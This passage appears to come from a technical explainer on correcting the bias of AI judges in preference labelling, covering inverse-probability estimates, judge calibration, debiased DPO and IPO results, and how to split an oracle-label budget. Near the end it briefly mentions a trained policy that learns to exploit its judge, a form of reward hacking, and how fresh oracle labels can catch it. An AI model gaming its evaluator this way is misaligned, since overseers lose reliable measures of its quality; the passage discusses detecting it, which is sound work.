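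The table applies the formula to five invented pairs, of which the first two are flagged and always go to the oracle.

| Pair | Judge's label | Oracle's label | Chance | Value if the oracle labels it | Value if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The oracle's true average is 2/5, or 0.4. If the oracle labels pair 3, the values add up to 1 and the estimate is 0.2. If it doesn't, they add up to 3 and the estimate is 0.6. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages 0.4, equal to the true average. Replacing the judge's labels with the oracle's wherever they exist would give 0.4 or 0.6, which averages 0.5.

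If pair 3 had no chance of going to the oracle, its value would always be 1 and the estimate would always be 0.6. The formula cannot correct errors on pairs that the oracle never labels, so every pair needs a chance above zero of being sent. Always sending only the top-scoring 20% leaves the other 80% with no chance.

A very small sampling probability p makes the estimate unstable. With p = 0.001, one disagreement counts a thousand times, so the estimate varies widely depending on whether the sample includes it. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) attributes poor results from uncertainty-based sampling to such extreme values.

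Zrnic and Candès show that the estimate is most precise when a pair's chance of going to the oracle is proportional to the judge's typical error, which for labels of 0 and 1 is the square root of its error rate. If the judge is wrong on 40% of flagged pairs and 15% of the others, flagged pairs should be only 1.6 times as likely to go to the oracle. Targeted relabelling favours flagged pairs far more than this. In surveys after the 2020 US election, sampling people by a model's uncertainty gave the same precision as uniform sampling with about 25% fewer labels. When the model was trained on only ten examples, uncertainty sampling could be worse than uniform sampling.

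### Calibrating the judge on a small sample

An audit can also show how far to trust each score. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) fits a curve, sigmoid(bz), that turns the difference z between two judge scores into the probability that the oracle prefers the first response. A small oracle-labelled sample determines b. With 480 responses scored by GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the oracle, the fitted b was 4.26. A score difference of 0.1 therefore means a 60% chance that the oracle prefers the higher-scored response, and a difference of 0.3 means a 78% chance. A developer could train on these probabilities instead of treating every judge label as certain.

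The judge chose the same winner as the oracle in 73.6% of the pairs it didn't tie, but it scored 61% of the responses exactly 0.85. Of 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt, it tied 23 and agreed with the oracle on 22 of the other 26. Eighteen of those 22 were easy comparisons with a deliberately unhelpful policy, and the judge agreed with the oracle on only 4 of the remaining 8 pairs.

A single curve also treats all pairs with the same score difference alike, including those where length misled the judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), whose data Sood reused, added response length to the calibration, which raised the share of policy pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. Without calibration, the paper's 95% confidence intervals never contained the true score in 50 repetitions.

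### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to training. Their first method, debiased DPO (DDPO), computes the DPO loss on the judge's labels and subtracts an estimate of the judge's effect on it:

loss = average of L(J) − average over human-labelled pairs of w × [L(J) − L(O)].

L(J) is the loss with the judge's label, and L(O) is the loss with the human label. The weight w corrects for human-labelled pairs whose responses came from a different model. It is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the responses, so it equals 1 when the models are the same.

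If people label a random fifth of the pairs and the first average covers every pair, the estimator is the inverse-probability formula with p = 0.2 and losses in place of labels. A labelled pair counts once if the person and the judge agree, and contributes 5 × L(O) − 4 × L(J) if they disagree, where L(O) is the loss under the person's label and L(J) is the loss under the judge's.

The ordinary DPO weight, 1 − P, shrinks towards zero as P, the policy's probability for the labelled winner, rises. With the correction, a disagreement has a weight of 1 − P + 4, which never falls below 4. If people labelled only 1% of the pairs, the minimum would be 99. Over many pairs, the extra weight offsets the judge's errors on similar pairs that nobody checked. But a large model could memorise the corrected pairs and keep widening their margins without generalising to the unchecked ones.

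The guarantee limits how far the policy's true reward can fall below the best possible, to the order of

[1 / (βε)] × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in w)].

N is the number of judge labels, n the number of human labels, ν the rate at which judge and human labels disagree, and v the complexity of the set of possible policies. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a set of policies that includes the best one and has finite complexity, and probabilities and weights that never fall below ε. Reducing disagreement from 40% to 10% shrinks the second term as much as collecting four times as many human labels.

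### Debiased identity preference optimization

The second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. It builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference model's, with a KL penalty. At each update, DIPO generates new responses and computes

corrected win rate = judge's estimated win rate − weighted average of (J − O).

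The second average covers the human-labelled pairs. A pair gets more weight if the current policy and the reference model are more likely to produce its two responses than the model that wrote them was.

These weights can become extreme. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the original model did, the ratio for the whole response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. DIPO clips the weights, but the theory assumes that clipping never changes them.

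In DIPO's bound, the long-run error depends on the product of the judge's error and the error in the estimated response probabilities, so a small error in one reduces the effect of the other. With many judge labels, the win-rate estimate also reaches the lowest possible variance. But this result and the bound on the final policy both assume that the judge's error shrinks towards zero as the data grow, which is awkward for a method meant for biased judges.

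### Results with 20% human labels

In the main DDPO experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate the judge, then restored the correct label on a random 20% of pairs. They tested no other share of corrected pairs, so their results can't show how few human labels would be enough.

The table gives win rates in per cent. For sentiment, a classifier compared film reviews from the trained policy with those from the policy before preference training. For the other tasks, a language model compared responses with reference answers. Temperature sets how random the policy's responses are. The mixed labels include the judge's labels and the restored ones.

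| Task and temperature | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all correct labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 77% |
| Summarization, 0.1 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 90% |
| Summarization, 1.0 | 45.5 | 63.9 | 62.1 | 111% |
| Dialogue, 0.1 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 92% |
| Dialogue, 0.7 | 59.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 102% |
| Dialogue, two model labellers, 0.1 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 60% |
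| Dialogue, two model labellers, 0.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 53% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to real judges. In these experiments, a small Qwen model was the judge and a larger one stood in for people, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs. The error rate was close to the 40% in the other experiments, but DDPO closed only just over half of the gap. Random flips are easier to correct than a model's consistent mistakes, and most of the evidence for DDPO comes from random flips.

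The experiments also lack a policy trained on the correct 20% alone. If that policy did about as well as DDPO, the judge's labels would be adding nothing. Xia and colleagues did not compare DDPO with rDPO, which corrects random flips without human labels if the flip rate is known.

The results for DIPO are weaker. DIPO+ adds a second estimate that uses only the human labels. Sampled IPO trains on existing responses instead of fresh ones and doesn't correct the labels.

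| Task and temperature | IPO, mixed labels | Sampled IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | IPO, all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 79.9 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Summarization, 0.1 | 66.2 | 73.1 | 71.7 | 77.6 | 85.3 |
| Summarization, 1.0 | 54.7 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 68.1 | 83.9 |
| Dialogue, 0.1 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| Dialogue, 0.7 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| Summarization, two model labellers, 0.1 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 84.3 |
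| Summarization, two model labellers, 1.0 | 65.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 73.1 | 82.7 |

DIPO beat IPO with mixed labels in all seven rows, but it did worse than Sampled IPO in four of them. DIPO+ beat Sampled IPO in six, so its lead over Sampled IPO comes mainly from the extra weight on human labels.

None of the "human" labels in the DIPO experiments came from people, because the policy kept generating new responses. In the first summarization and dialogue experiments, Qwen3-1.7B both supplied these labels and judged the final policies, so the evaluation could favour policies that had learned that model's preferences. Qwen3-1.7B was also the unreliable judge in the DDPO experiment with two model labellers.

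### Splitting the budget with targeted relabelling

Targeted relabelling repairs particular labels, while these corrections remove the judge's average bias and leave the other wrong labels in the dataset. In the win-rate example, the judge disagreed with the oracle on 15% of pairs, but its errors partly cancelled, so its estimated win rate was only 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 points corrects the win rate but doesn't show which labels are wrong.

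A developer who wants both can mix the two kinds of sampling. Zrnic and Candès set each pair's chance to

p = (1 − τ) × (targeted chance) + τ × (uniform chance),

where τ is between 0 and 1. The table applies this to a budget of 20,000 oracle labels for the 100,000 pairs, with the disagreement rates of 40% and 15%. The last two columns give the margin of error on the overall disagreement rate and the number of times each correction on an unflagged pair counts in the formula.

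| τ | Flagged pairs labelled | Other pairs labelled | Labels changed | Margin (points) | Weight of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 8,000 | unknown | – |
| 0.025 | 19,600 | 400 | 7,900 | 2.8 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 18,400 | 1,600 | 7,600 | 1.4 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 5 |

Moving the first 400 labels to the audit means about 100 fewer changed labels, but this is clearly worthwhile because the audit provides the only measurement of the judge's errors on the other 80,000 pairs. However, a weight of 200 is far too high for a training loss. Matching the weight of 5 in the DDPO experiments would halve the number of changed labels.

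For most developers, doing a small audit and then relabelling any group of pairs with a high error rate seems a better use of the budget than DDPO. DDPO makes more sense when a large random set of human labels already exists, or when the judge's errors show no pattern that could be built into a selection score.

Some methods are meant to remove the bias without an oracle. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, for example, proposes losses that correct for noise without clean labels. Such methods have to assume something about the errors, because a bias that affects all of the judge's labels can't be detected from those labels alone.

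### When the prompts or the policy change

A correction applies to pairs like those in the audit. If only the mix of prompts changes, the developer can sometimes adjust the correction. Suppose programming makes up 20% of the audited pairs and has a 30% disagreement rate, while the rest have a rate of 11.25%, so the overall rate is 15%. If programming grows to half of the prompts, the expected overall rate is 20.6%. This adjustment works only if the rate within each subject stays the same and the audit included enough pairs on each subject.

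Another adjustment, used in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), relies on two error rates for the judge, one for pairs where A is better and one for pairs where B is better. It still works if A wins more or less often than before, as long as both error rates stay constant. In a test by Landesberg and Narayan, A won about half of the test pairs but 30% or 70% of the calibration pairs. The two-rate method was off by less than 1 point on average, while their own calibration method was off by 14 points. When the samples matched, their method's error was less than a third of the two-rate method's.

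Neither adjustment corrects for a policy that has learned to exploit the judge, because the judge's error rates then change even on the same prompts. Reweighting old responses doesn't help much either. When Landesberg and Narayan reweighted about 5,000 responses from one model to represent a larger model, extreme weights reduced the effective sample size to about 35. Even after they smoothed the weights, the estimates ranked policies no better than chance.

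They recommend 50 to 200 fresh oracle labels for each new policy, to test whether the calibrated judge is still right on average. Three of their four new policies passed. The deliberately unhelpful one failed because the judge overrated its responses by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For preference pairs with a 15% disagreement rate, 200 labels are enough to measure the average bias to within about 5 points, so the test can miss a smaller change. It can also miss errors that cancel out, such as overrating long answers and underrating short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the average error within each tenth of the score range. If a policy fails, the developer has to collect new oracle labels on its responses and recalibrate the judge, because subtracting the average error wouldn't show which kinds of response caused the error.
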